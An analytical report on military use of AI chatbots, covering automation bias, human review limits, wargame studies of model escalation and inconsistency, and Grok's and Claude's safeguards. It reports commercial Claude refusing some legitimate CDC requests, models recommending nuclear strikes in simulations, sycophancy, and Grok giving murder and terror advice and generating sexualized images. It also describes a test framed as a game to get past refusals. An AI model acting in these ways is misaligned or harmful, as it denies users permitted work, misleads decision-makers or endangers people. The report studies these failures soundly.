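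Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied automation bias in a national security setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as their own side's or an adversary's. After a first answer, participants might receive a suggestion, which they were told came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn also measured participants' knowledge of AI and experience with it.

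People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which leveled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and self-confidence also affected whether people switched their answers.

The participants were ordinary adults with nothing at stake, and the advice was a simple identification rather than several paragraphs of argument. Trained analysts may well behave differently. Still, the result is a warning that a short introductory course might move people from wariness to the level of knowledge at which they trust the machine too much. The Pentagon gave chatbots to all its personnel at once, and a large share of them are probably near that level now.

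Experiments with language models suggest that longer training does not remove the problem either. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan for *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as ordinary references. Half received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

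Physicians given the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, and those given the flawed ones scored 73.3%, a gap of 11.6 percentage points across all six cases. If the planted errors did not lower scores on the three cases with sound recommendations, the gap on the other three must have been about 23 points. The trial was small, and intelligence analysis differs from medicine in many ways. But the physicians were working in their own field, had learned that the tool makes mistakes, and were free to ignore it.

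The way an answer is presented also affects whether people rely on it. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer questions with a language model's help, and varied what came with the model's answers. Explanations made people rely on the answers more, whether the answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. CSET likewise warns that language models can make users more willing to accept erroneous recommendations, partly by fabricating justifications. The ship report would have been persuasive for the same reason. A reviewer is more likely to question a bare alert that reads "nuclear components, 60%" than a well-organized report with plausible reasoning, because the report seems to have answered the reviewer's questions already.

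Outside experiments, people may check even less. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 office and professional workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025). Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking when they used it, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. Self-reports are weak evidence of what people do, and the survey can't show that confidence caused the lack of scrutiny. Still, the pattern is what one would expect with a tool that is usually right. Someone who has checked fifty answers and found them all good has reason to check the next one less carefully, and is then more likely to miss an error in it.

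### Is a human in the loop enough?

Pentagon officials often answer concerns about AI by saying that there is a "human in the loop", meaning that a person makes the decision. Both events of 2026 met that description. An analyst chose to send the report about the ship, and commanders chose to act on it. If Petraeus is right, a person also approved the strike on the school.

A "human in the loop" can be someone who reads a recommendation and clicks "approve" or someone who repeats the analysis from the original evidence. The officials who stopped the boarding did something closer to repeating the analysis. Their success is good evidence that human review can work, but only when the reviewer has access to the original evidence, enough time to examine it and the authority to halt the operation. Ornedo reported that one of CNN's sources complained there was "no real guidance" on how a human in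 the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces.

Defenders of military AI make the strong point that human analysts make mistakes too. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had proposed the target, believing the building was a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, then the CIA director, told Congress that the maps and databases did not show the embassy's current location. No AI was involved, and the failure closely resembles the one in Minab. Even in Minab, people had let the database go out of date. Target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder.

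Software might have caught some of those errors. Experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automated comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag suspicious targets for human review. A program can check every entry in a database this way overnight, which no team of analysts could do. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said that it was already hard to find people for targeting jobs by 2017. AI should be judged against analysts working with limited time and staff.

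Medicine provides some evidence that a language model can catch professionals' mistakes. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Robert Korom and colleagues described a trial by OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, that covered 39,849 patient visits. A model read the clinicians' notes in the background as they worked and alerted them to possible problems. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the design is instructive. The clinician formed a judgment before the model looked for faults in it, so each could correct the other. The analyst in the ship incident apparently started from the model's conclusion and had no earlier judgment to compare it with.

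Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, a person and an AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the human was the better of the two, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One likely reason is that people who know a subject well can tell when to overrule the AI, while people who know it less well overrule it at the wrong times.

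The point about human error therefore answers anyone who wants to keep AI out of intelligence work altogether, but it does not show that a human in the loop is sufficient. Analysts who err often enough to need a machine's help will also miss some of its mistakes. And when staff know that software is checking the data, they may check it less themselves, as seems to have happened at Central Command, so that the software's check partly replaces theirs.

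### How much a team can check

Even careful reviewers can read only so much. Suppose a unit produces N reports a day, and a share e of them contain a serious error. Reviewers have time to check C of the reports fully, choosing them at random, and a full check finds an error, if there is one, with probability d. The number of faulty reports that get through each day is then

e × (N − d × C)

In a hypothetical unit, five reviewers each spend six hours a day checking reports, at half an hour per report, so together they can check 60 a day. Before the unit adopts a chatbot, it produces exactly 60 reports a day, of which 5%, or three, are seriously wrong. A full check finds 80% of the errors, so the reviewers catch an average of 2.4 faulty reports a day and miss 0.6, or about three in a working week.

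With the chatbot, the unit produces 300 reports a day with the same error rate, so 15 are faulty. The reviewers still check 60 reports and catch 2.4 errors, so 15 − 2.4 = 12.6 faulty reports get through each day. That is 21 times as many as before, even though the reviewers are no less careful and the chatbot is no less accurate than the people it replaced.

A more accurate chatbot would only partly solve the problem. If its error rate were halved to 2.5%, 6.3 faulty reports would still get through. To bring that number back to 0.6, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.24%, or one report in 420. Reviewers could instead spend six minutes on every report, but if they found 20% of the errors that way, 12 faulty reports would get through, which is hardly an improvement.

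These numbers are invented, but targeting in the first days of the Iran war involved similar volumes. If an analyst needed an hour to verify each target, checking the roughly 1,000 that Claude reportedly suggested on the first day would have taken 125 analysts a full eight-hour shift. Planners had presumably examined many of the targets before the war, so the actual workload may have been smaller. But the school was among the sites that staff had already reviewed.

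A unit can add reviewers, produce fewer reports or choose more carefully which ones to check. Suppose a screening program picks out 60 of the 300 reports, and these contain 12 of the 15 errors. The reviewers would catch 9.6 and 5.4 would get through, which is less than half as many as with random checks but still nine times the original number. No one would check the three faulty reports that the program missed. A unit can also rank reports by what people might do with them. Any report that could lead to a boarding or a strike would then get a full check against the original evidence before it circulates, however confident it sounds. Under that rule, someone would have opened the intercepts about the Chinese ship before any aircraft took off.

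## Inconsistent and escalatory advice in crises

A chatbot can give bad advice without stating anything false. If a staff officer asks how to respond to a blockade, the answer is a judgment, and no source document can prove it wrong. Researchers have therefore looked for signs that the judgment is unreliable. A model may recommend different actions when asked the same question twice, or change its recommendation with the wording of the question or the opinion the user seems to hold. It may also lean towards force across many different crises.

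Most of the tests are wargames, in which players choose actions for countries in a simulated conflict, or written scenarios with a list of possible responses. Several of the tests reward aggression, so their high rates of nuclear use are weak evidence of what a model would advise in a real crisis. There is stronger evidence that models give inconsistent advice and that their advice changes with the wording of the scenario.

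### Different answers to the same question

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) described a crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan to five models, all now superseded, and asked each to advise the president in its own words. The study ran 20 simulations per model, each consisting of 20 answers to the same prompt.

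Such answers are hard to compare because two texts can describe the same plan in different words. The researchers used a program that represents each word as a list of numbers reflecting its meaning in context. It matches each word in one answer with the word closest in meaning in another and calculates a similarity, B, usually between 0 and 1. The inconsistency score is the average of 1 − B over all 190 pairs of the 20 answers.

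The researchers altered some ordinary texts to learn what a given score meant. The average score was 0.08 when they replaced words with synonyms, 0.17 when they rearranged the sentences, and 0.37 when they changed the meaning but kept similar wording. They treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of a difference in substance, and all five models scored above 0.25.

One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73 for inconsistency. Both included going to the United Nations and strengthening a naval task force. But one also included withdrawing a destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops, while the other included letting sailors use flares and sound cannons against militia boats. Two answers can therefore score high without being opposites, though the difference here could decide whether a confrontation at sea gets worse.

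Newer models are inconsistent too. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers are from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, and Scale AI, a company that tests models. Experts wrote 151 scenarios. In the 76 about escalation, the model had to recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The team varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, and gave each model every prompt five times with the options in random order.

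All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Gemini was the most consistent, at 72%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 was the least consistent, at 25%. On 24% of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Five matching answers is a demanding standard, and at least four matched on 67% of the prompts. These figures give a minimum for how often two officers who asked the same question would receive different recommendations. If exactly four answers match, 4 of the 10 possible pairs differ. If three or fewer match, at least 6 of the 10 do. The share of differing pairs is therefore at least

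(0.67 − 0.43) × 0.4 + 0.33 × 0.6 ≈ 0.29

Human experts disagree too, and the benchmark has no human answers for comparison. But an officer who asks a chatbot once sees a single confident answer and, unlike a commander who hears two advisers disagree, gets no sign that the question is hard. Consistency also does not guarantee restraint. Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9% of its answers.

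Some of the variation comes from a setting called temperature, T, which controls how randomly the software picks each token. The software raises every probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose, for simplicity, that this rule applies to whole recommendations, and that at T = 1 a model would recommend restraint 70% of the time, a threat 20% and an attack 10%. Lowering T to 0.5 squares these probabilities to 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, which rescale to about 91%, 7% and 2%. A lower temperature makes the most likely answer more common, even if that answer is an attack. Shrivastava and colleagues still found differences in substance between answers at T = 0.2.

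### Answers that change with the wording

At a temperature (T) of 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so an identical prompt should get an identical answer. But people word the same question in different ways. When Shrivastava and colleagues wrote 20 versions of their prompt with the same meaning, the answers at T = 0 differed in substance. For most of the models, rewording the prompt caused about as much inconsistency as repeating one prompt at T = 0.2.

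The language a model reasons in can matter much more. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with an opponent that could not retaliate, and ran each combination of model, scenario and language 30 times. In the scenario where the country was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to launch in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese runs. Gemini Pro 3.1 chose to launch in 53% of runs in English, 13% in Japanese and 100% in French.

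Touchent also tested adding an instruction to write all analysis in English. Sonnet's launch rate for the English prompt rose from 40% to 93%, although the instruction did not mention the crisis. When the instruction was to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%.

Launching always won this game, and Touchent told the model that its leaders expected to win. The prompt did not mention civilians. Touchent presented the task as a game because some models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language, but because the setup favored launching, these absolute rates are weak evidence about real advice. The differences between conditions are better evidence because the rules stayed the same while the instruction about language changed.

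The advice also varies with the country receiving it. In the nuclear benchmark, models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, in otherwise identical situations. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. In a small sample of answers that the researchers read closely, a quarter of those for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

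An earlier study found nearly the reverse for conventional force. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) put 66,473 questions based on 400 scenarios to seven models. The models generally recommended more forceful action to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports the same pattern for eight models, with France also receiving more forceful advice. The two benchmarks used different models and questions, so they don't show whether newer models behave differently. Either result is a problem for an analyst who uses a chatbot to predict an adversary's next move, because the prediction may depend partly on the country's name rather than on the situation.

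The options a model is given also affect its advice. In the 2025 study, Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended that the United States use force more than half the time when the only choices were force and no force. When it could also recommend threatening force, it usually chose that.

Wording does not always have a large effect. In the nuclear benchmark, some versions added sentences stating that the country's survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. These sentences increased the share of nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change. An officer can't tell in advance which phrases will affect which model, so each model needs to be tested separately.

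### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is researchers' term for a model's tendency to side with its user. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a definition with three conditions. The user must give a cue that invites agreement, the answer must move towards it, and the model must give up independent judgment or omit a needed correction as a result. The answer need not contain a factual error. Suppose an officer writes, "I'm leaning towards a blockade. What are the risks?" The answer would be sycophantic if it played down the risks because the officer favours a blockade, but not if it were merely polite.

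The simplest test is to ask a model the same question with and without the user's opinion and measure how much its answers change. Other tests continue the conversation, such as SYCON Bench, which measures how soon and how often a model changes its position under repeated pressure. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes this benchmark, along with work by Cheng and colleagues on personal advice, in which AI systems approved of users' actions more often than humans did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical.

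Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object that researchers measure sycophancy in five ways and don't check how people perceive the answers. If a model sensibly changes its answer in response to a good argument, a crude test could count this as sycophancy.

The crisis experiments provide little evidence on this point. The nuclear benchmark included a local official's opinion in every question about arms control or acquiring nuclear weapons. It didn't test the same questions without the opinion, so the results can't show whether the opinion swayed the models. A chatbot may plausibly favor a plan its user already prefers, as people often do when giving a friend personal advice, but the size of the effect in military planning is unknown.

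### Do models lean towards force?

The best-known early experiment is by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each game, copies of one model played eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three situations (a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack) and repeated each game ten times.

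Every action had a score, from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for nuclear escalation. All five models escalated at first, and none showed a predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base, the only one without training on human ratings, escalated the most. Nuclear attacks were rare, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation. On this scale, one nuclear attack outweighs 29 acts of disarmament, so a few extreme choices can raise the average of a mostly peaceful game. The same paper summarizes a 2025 follow-up on 12 newer models, which produced similar results.

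Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate test on models from late 2025 and earlier. For *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved simultaneously. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave them values from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only descriptions.

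GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games with and without a deadline. Without one, its highest-level action in each game had a median of 175, the level for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it lost every game against the other two models. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, the median rose to 900, close to a final nuclear warning, and it won six of eight games. In one game, it held back for 18 turns and then chose a campaign of nuclear strikes on turn 19.

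Payne reports that 95% of the games crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use. That figure overstates actual use because it counts every action at or above the threshold, including two higher levels that are threats. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Two resulted from a rule that occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to represent accidents. The third was a deliberate choice by Gemini, in a scenario whose instructions included the warning that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction".

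The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more forceful action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. The scenarios differed in story and stakes as well as deadlines, so Payne could not fully isolate the effect of deadlines. The exact percentages are also uncertain because there were only 21 games.

In more than 600 choices, no model picked any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. This result is harder to attribute to the scoring. The mildest concession, a symbolic gesture, had a value of −5, compared with 0 for returning all forces to their starting positions. Territory depended on the gap between the two sides' values, so choosing the gesture instead would have given up almost no extra territory. The scenario texts may explain the result better, since several included warnings that backing down would invite further challenges.

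The three 2026 experiments show that how often a model uses nuclear weapons depends heavily on the design of the test, so a rate for "AI" in general means little without specifying the game. GPT-5.2 launched nuclear weapons in at least 93% of runs in every version of Touchent's game, but it never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war in Payne's games. In the nuclear benchmark, which had no points to win, every model, including GPT-5.2, chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its escalation answers. The benchmark's models made nuclear threats more often, in 8% to 22% of answers.

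### Human players and simple remedies

Researchers need a basis for comparison to show that models lean towards force. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in a two-move wargame about the United States and China. The models and the humans agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models' aggressiveness depended on whether they were told to simulate a discussion among the players or to state the team's actions directly. The simulated discussions had little real interaction, and the models could not reproduce the effect of players' backgrounds.

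Some escalation is an ordinary response to a worsening situation, in humans as well as in models. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models with students in American university programs who had received the same briefings and options in four crisis exercises. Three of the exercises had two rounds, and both the students and the models generally chose more severe actions in the second.

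But the models became less like the students as the exercises went on, matching 25% to 54% of the students' choices in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. The samples were small (63 and 45 decisions), and students aren't an ideal standard for military judgment. The mismatch between the models' explanations and their actions is perhaps more useful to a planner. The explanations mostly stressed stability and cooperation even as the actions became more severe, so a moderate tone is not good evidence that a plan is moderate.

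Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, argue that users can control escalation with simple changes to settings and prompts. They reran the neutral version of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, ten times for each change they tried. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score from 6.37 to 3.33, or 48%. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut it to 2.76, or 57%, and eliminated nuclear actions. Giving the model a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8%.

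Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature. Their experiment is good evidence that escalation is not a fixed trait of language models. It is weaker evidence that the remedies produce good advice, because Elbaum and Panter tested only one model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. A country can keep its escalation score low by giving up everything it wanted to protect. If one added request can make advice much milder, another could presumably make it more aggressive.

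Outside wargames, chatbots' advice is improving but still poor by at least one standard. The Institute for Integrated Transitions, which works on conflict resolution, tested six chatbots on three real conflicts in 2025 and again in 2026. Its *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026) reports that all the major systems still scored below the 50 points needed to pass.

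The evidence shows that models differ in how aggressive their advice is, and that the same model can be restrained in one setting and aggressive in another. It also shows that a single answer doesn't reliably predict how the model would answer if asked again. It doesn't establish that current models generally give more aggressive advice than people do.

### Asking a chatbot for courses of action

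No military is known to let a chatbot choose its response to a crisis. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is a strong reason not to read the wargames as forecasts, but a weaker reason not to use them to judge chatbots' advice, because an adviser can influence a decision without making it.

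A course of action is a possible plan for carrying out a mission. Staffs usually prepare several for a commander to compare, and a chatbot can draft them in minutes. In the Iran war, the American military used AI to help assemble strike packages as well as to suggest targets, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), though the article doesn't establish that chatbots did this work. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that offers commanders ranked courses of action. They argue that such software can introduce errors, bias and escalation risks even though a person makes the final choice.

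A commander can choose only from the plans presented, so if a chatbot leaves out a sound option, comparing the others carefully won't recover it. Automation bias may also make the top-ranked plan harder to reject. In a small example from the nuclear benchmark, Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of arms control questions, and models chose it in 14 of 24 answers. All 14 proposed cooperating with conditions, an option missing from the original questions, which allowed only cooperating or refusing.

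A staff officer can reduce the risk of missing an option by asking the same question more than once, each time in a new conversation. If a model includes a certain plan in 20% of its answers, the chance that n independent answers all omit it is 0.8ⁿ, which is 80% for one answer, 33% for five and 11% for ten. The officer can use the repeated answers to find more options, but not to rank them by how often they appear, since a plan that appears only occasionally isn't necessarily a bad one.

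The officer can also ask the chatbot for a recommendation without revealing a preference, then ask again with the deadline removed or the two countries' names exchanged. If the recommendation changes, the officer has to decide whether the changed detail justifies it. A real deadline may justify a different plan, but rewording the question with a synonym does not. The commander needs to see the prompt as well as the answer, because a list of forceful plans may simply reflect a request for only forceful plans.

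All this takes time, which is short in a crisis, so units would do better to test their chatbot on practice scenarios beforehand. They would have to repeat the tests whenever the model changes, because 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models in the nuclear benchmark differed significantly in their choices on escalation. None of these experiments tested the versions the Pentagon has configured for its own use. Both CSIS benchmarks and Payne's games also left out Grok, one of the three models on GenAI.mil.

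## Harmful outputs and who sets a model's limits

An accurate, consistent answer can still do harm, for example by telling someone how to commit a murder. Developers try to prevent such answers with guardrails, which are limits on what a model will say or do. But guardrails can also block work that soldiers and analysts are legally entitled to do. The Pentagon faced both problems in early 2026. Officials in several agencies warned that xAI's Grok had too few limits, and the Pentagon cut off Anthropic because it insisted on two limits.

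### Where the limits come from

Developers build some limits into a model by rewarding it during training for refusing dangerous requests, which makes harmful answers less likely but rarely impossible. They also write standing instructions, often called a system prompt, which the software places before every conversation and users usually don't see. Separate programs called filters examine requests or answers and can block them. Users also agree to follow a usage policy, which a contract can change for a particular customer, but neither the policy nor the contract affects what the model generates.

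Training a new version of a model usually takes weeks or months, but a supplier can rewrite the model's standing instructions in minutes. The model processes those instructions as part of the conversation, so one new sentence can affect every answer from then on without any change to the product name users see.

Military versions of a chatbot can have quite different limits from public ones. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, the public version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The usage policy for Pentagon work allowed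 analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its remaining prohibitions.

Removing a filter can greatly increase harmful answers even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model answers 2% of dangerous requests and a filter blocks 95% of those answers. Then 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests gets a harmful answer, compared with 20 in 1,000 without the filter.

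### Grok's record

In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on Musk's social network X, praised Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler". Belanger (2025) reported in *US government agency drops Grok after MechaHitler backlash, report says* that a change to Grok's prompting triggered this behavior.

xAI apologized a few days later and explained the cause in more detail. An update to the software around Grok, live for about 16 hours, had brought back old instructions. These told the chatbot not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, so it echoed extremist posts. xAI said the underlying language model was not at fault. Two months earlier the company had blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions for a run of replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, and had promised stricter review of such changes.

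This explanation may understate the role of the model's training. Grok's training material included posts from X, where Musk had asked users for things that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", according to the trade publication MeriTalk. A model with different training might have responded less extremely to the same instructions. The Pentagon awarded xAI its first contract in the same month as the antisemitic posts.

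In a March letter to Hegseth, Warren (2026) cited press reports of other failures. In early 2025, Grok gave users advice on committing murders and terrorist attacks. Researchers estimated that it generated more than three million sexualized images the following winter, including over 23,000 of children. State attorneys general and American allies opened investigations.

Musk has said that he wants to prevent child exploitation, and in January he restricted the image tools to paying customers. Fewer people could then make such images, but the restriction did not by itself change what the model would produce for subscribers. xAI does not seem to have published as detailed an explanation for the images, or for the advice on violence, as it did for the July posts.

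### Warnings from inside the government

Federal officials had doubts about Grok well before the Pentagon agreed in February 2026 to use it on classified systems. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026) described several warnings, citing mostly unnamed people familiar with them.

During the Biden administration, the CDAO declined to use Grok. CDAO officials found it hard to trace the data behind the model, considered its guardrails weak, and thought xAI had done too little red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses). In November 2024, the National Security Agency conducted a classified review of several language models and found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with others, including Claude. The findings deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok.

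A team studying AI at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, sent top officials a report saying that Grok's safety failures were not limited to unusual cases but "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". This means that Grok too often complied with unsafe requests when its outer protections were off. In *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk's Erratic and Sycophantic Grok Being Deployed*, Wilkins noted that GSA also considered the model too sycophantic and too easy to manipulate, and that the concerns reached the agency's head, Ed Forst.

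The team led by Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, raised Grok's safety problems in memos sent up the chain of command and questioned whether Grok met government standards and ethics. Johnson left in mid-February, partly out of concern that safety and governance "had become an afterthought" in the rush to expand AI, people familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal. Johnson did not confirm this and referred the newspaper to a post praising the team for delivering in "impossible situations".

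GSA's decisions about Grok were inconsistent. In August 2025 it dropped the model from a planned offering to federal agencies, after its leaders had reportedly rushed staff to make Grok available. It then told FedScoop that a model's absence was not "a final determination". In September it signed an agreement with xAI, and an official said the agency's AI safety team had tested Grok 4 and found it met GSA's guidelines, according to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. Yet in February 2026 Grok was still missing from USAi, GSA's site for trying out models, largely because of safety concerns. Officials had orders to put xAI's logo on the site anyway.

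The phrase "unguarded configurations" suggests that the contradiction arises partly because a model can pass a test with its filters on and fail with them off. Pressure from superiors may also have contributed. Josh Gruenbaum, a senior GSA official, said the agency had evaluated Grok through its established procedures and stood by its decision to keep the model available for purchase.

None of the underlying documents is public, and the NSA's review is older than Grok 4. But separate agencies under two administrations each warned that Grok was less well protected than its competitors, and their agreement is stronger evidence than any single anonymous account.

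The Pentagon did not answer the specific criticisms. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it was "excited" to have xAI on board and looked forward to putting Grok on GenAI.mil. xAI did not respond to the newspaper. According to Particle.news' *Pentagon Clears Musk's Grok for Classified Use Despite Safety Warnings*, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, called xAI after Forst raised concerns. The company told her that it had a separate platform for government and that safety fixes were under way.

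### What public failures say about the military version

xAI's answer about a separate platform is a serious one. Under the September 2025 agreement, GSA (2025) offered agencies a path to enterprise versions of Grok that follow the Pentagon's Impact Levels. The Grok that reached GenAI.mil in August 2026 is an approved version from a supplier called Starshield AI, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. It may have different instructions and filters from the chatbot on X.

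The likelihood that a public failure will recur in a military version depends on its cause. A version without image tools can't generate sexualized pictures. A version with different standing instructions would probably not have repeated the July posts, provided it also took nothing from X. But the military version may draw on X, because the Pentagon promised users real-time information from the platform when it announced its agreement with xAI in December 2025. The July episode is also evidence of how carefully xAI controlled changes to its product, and hosting the model separately does not fix that problem unless the Pentagon decides when changes take effect.

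Behavior learned in training is the most likely to carry over to a military version, which may well use the same underlying model. GSA's finding about unguarded configurations could matter more to the Pentagon than to the public, because soldiers have good reasons to ask about explosives or how to breach a building. A supplier may therefore loosen the filters for them and rely on the model's own judgment for other requests.

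People who had reviewed Grok in a government setting told The Wall Street Journal that recent tests showed it to be more susceptible than other models to data poisoning, the planting of false or manipulated material in a model's data. These tests are more relevant to military work than the posts on X are, though the newspaper gave no scores. Officials also found Grok good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in wargames. It may be better at this because it seldom refuses requests.

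A separate version of a chatbot can protect against overnight changes. According to the court order, a Claude model on the Pentagon's systems is static, and Anthropic can't update it remotely. To change it, Anthropic has to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. With any chatbot, this protection also requires the standing instructions to stay fixed between tests.

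### Limits that block lawful work

In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). An epidemiologist and a terrorist can ask similar questions about dangerous germs, and a general-purpose model has little information to distinguish them. Government lawyers later cited the episode repeatedly against Anthropic. The company worked with the CDC and outside partners to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result.

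A bad refusal is at least visible, unlike an invented cargo. In an emergency, though, even an obvious refusal costs time.

A different sort of unwelcome answer appeared when GenAI.mil opened in December 2025. An American attack on a suspected drug boat had become controversial because a second missile killed two survivors of the first. A Reddit user posted what appeared to be the portal's reply to a hypothetical version of the attack, in which a commander orders a second missile to kill two people clinging to the wreckage. Asked whether this violated Pentagon policy, the chatbot called it "an unambiguously illegal order" that a service member would have to disobey, as Wilkins reported in *Hegseth's New Pentagon AI Is Telling Military Personnel His Boat Strike Was Completely Illegal*.

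An anonymous user's screenshot is poor evidence, but Straight Arrow News found a military source who had asked the chatbot the same question and received a similar answer. The answer, presumably from Google's Gemini, also matches the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, which gives firing on shipwrecked people as an example of a clearly illegal order. So the answer probably didn't reflect a limit Google had imposed on the Pentagon.

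However, the user had specified that the second missile was meant to kill the survivors. The reply might have been more equivocal if the prompt had said the missile was meant to sink the wreck. The quality of a chatbot's legal opinion depends on the facts in the question, and the opinion doesn't replace a military lawyer's advice. Suppliers can shape these opinions, and so can the Pentagon if it writes the standing instructions for its own version. It could make the answers more cautious or more permissive without most users knowing.

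### Anthropic's two restrictions

In fall 2025, while discussing a version of Claude for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and make the model available to the military "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's argument on weapons was mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake might be. On surveillance, the company argued that AI enables things that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found these terms unacceptable.

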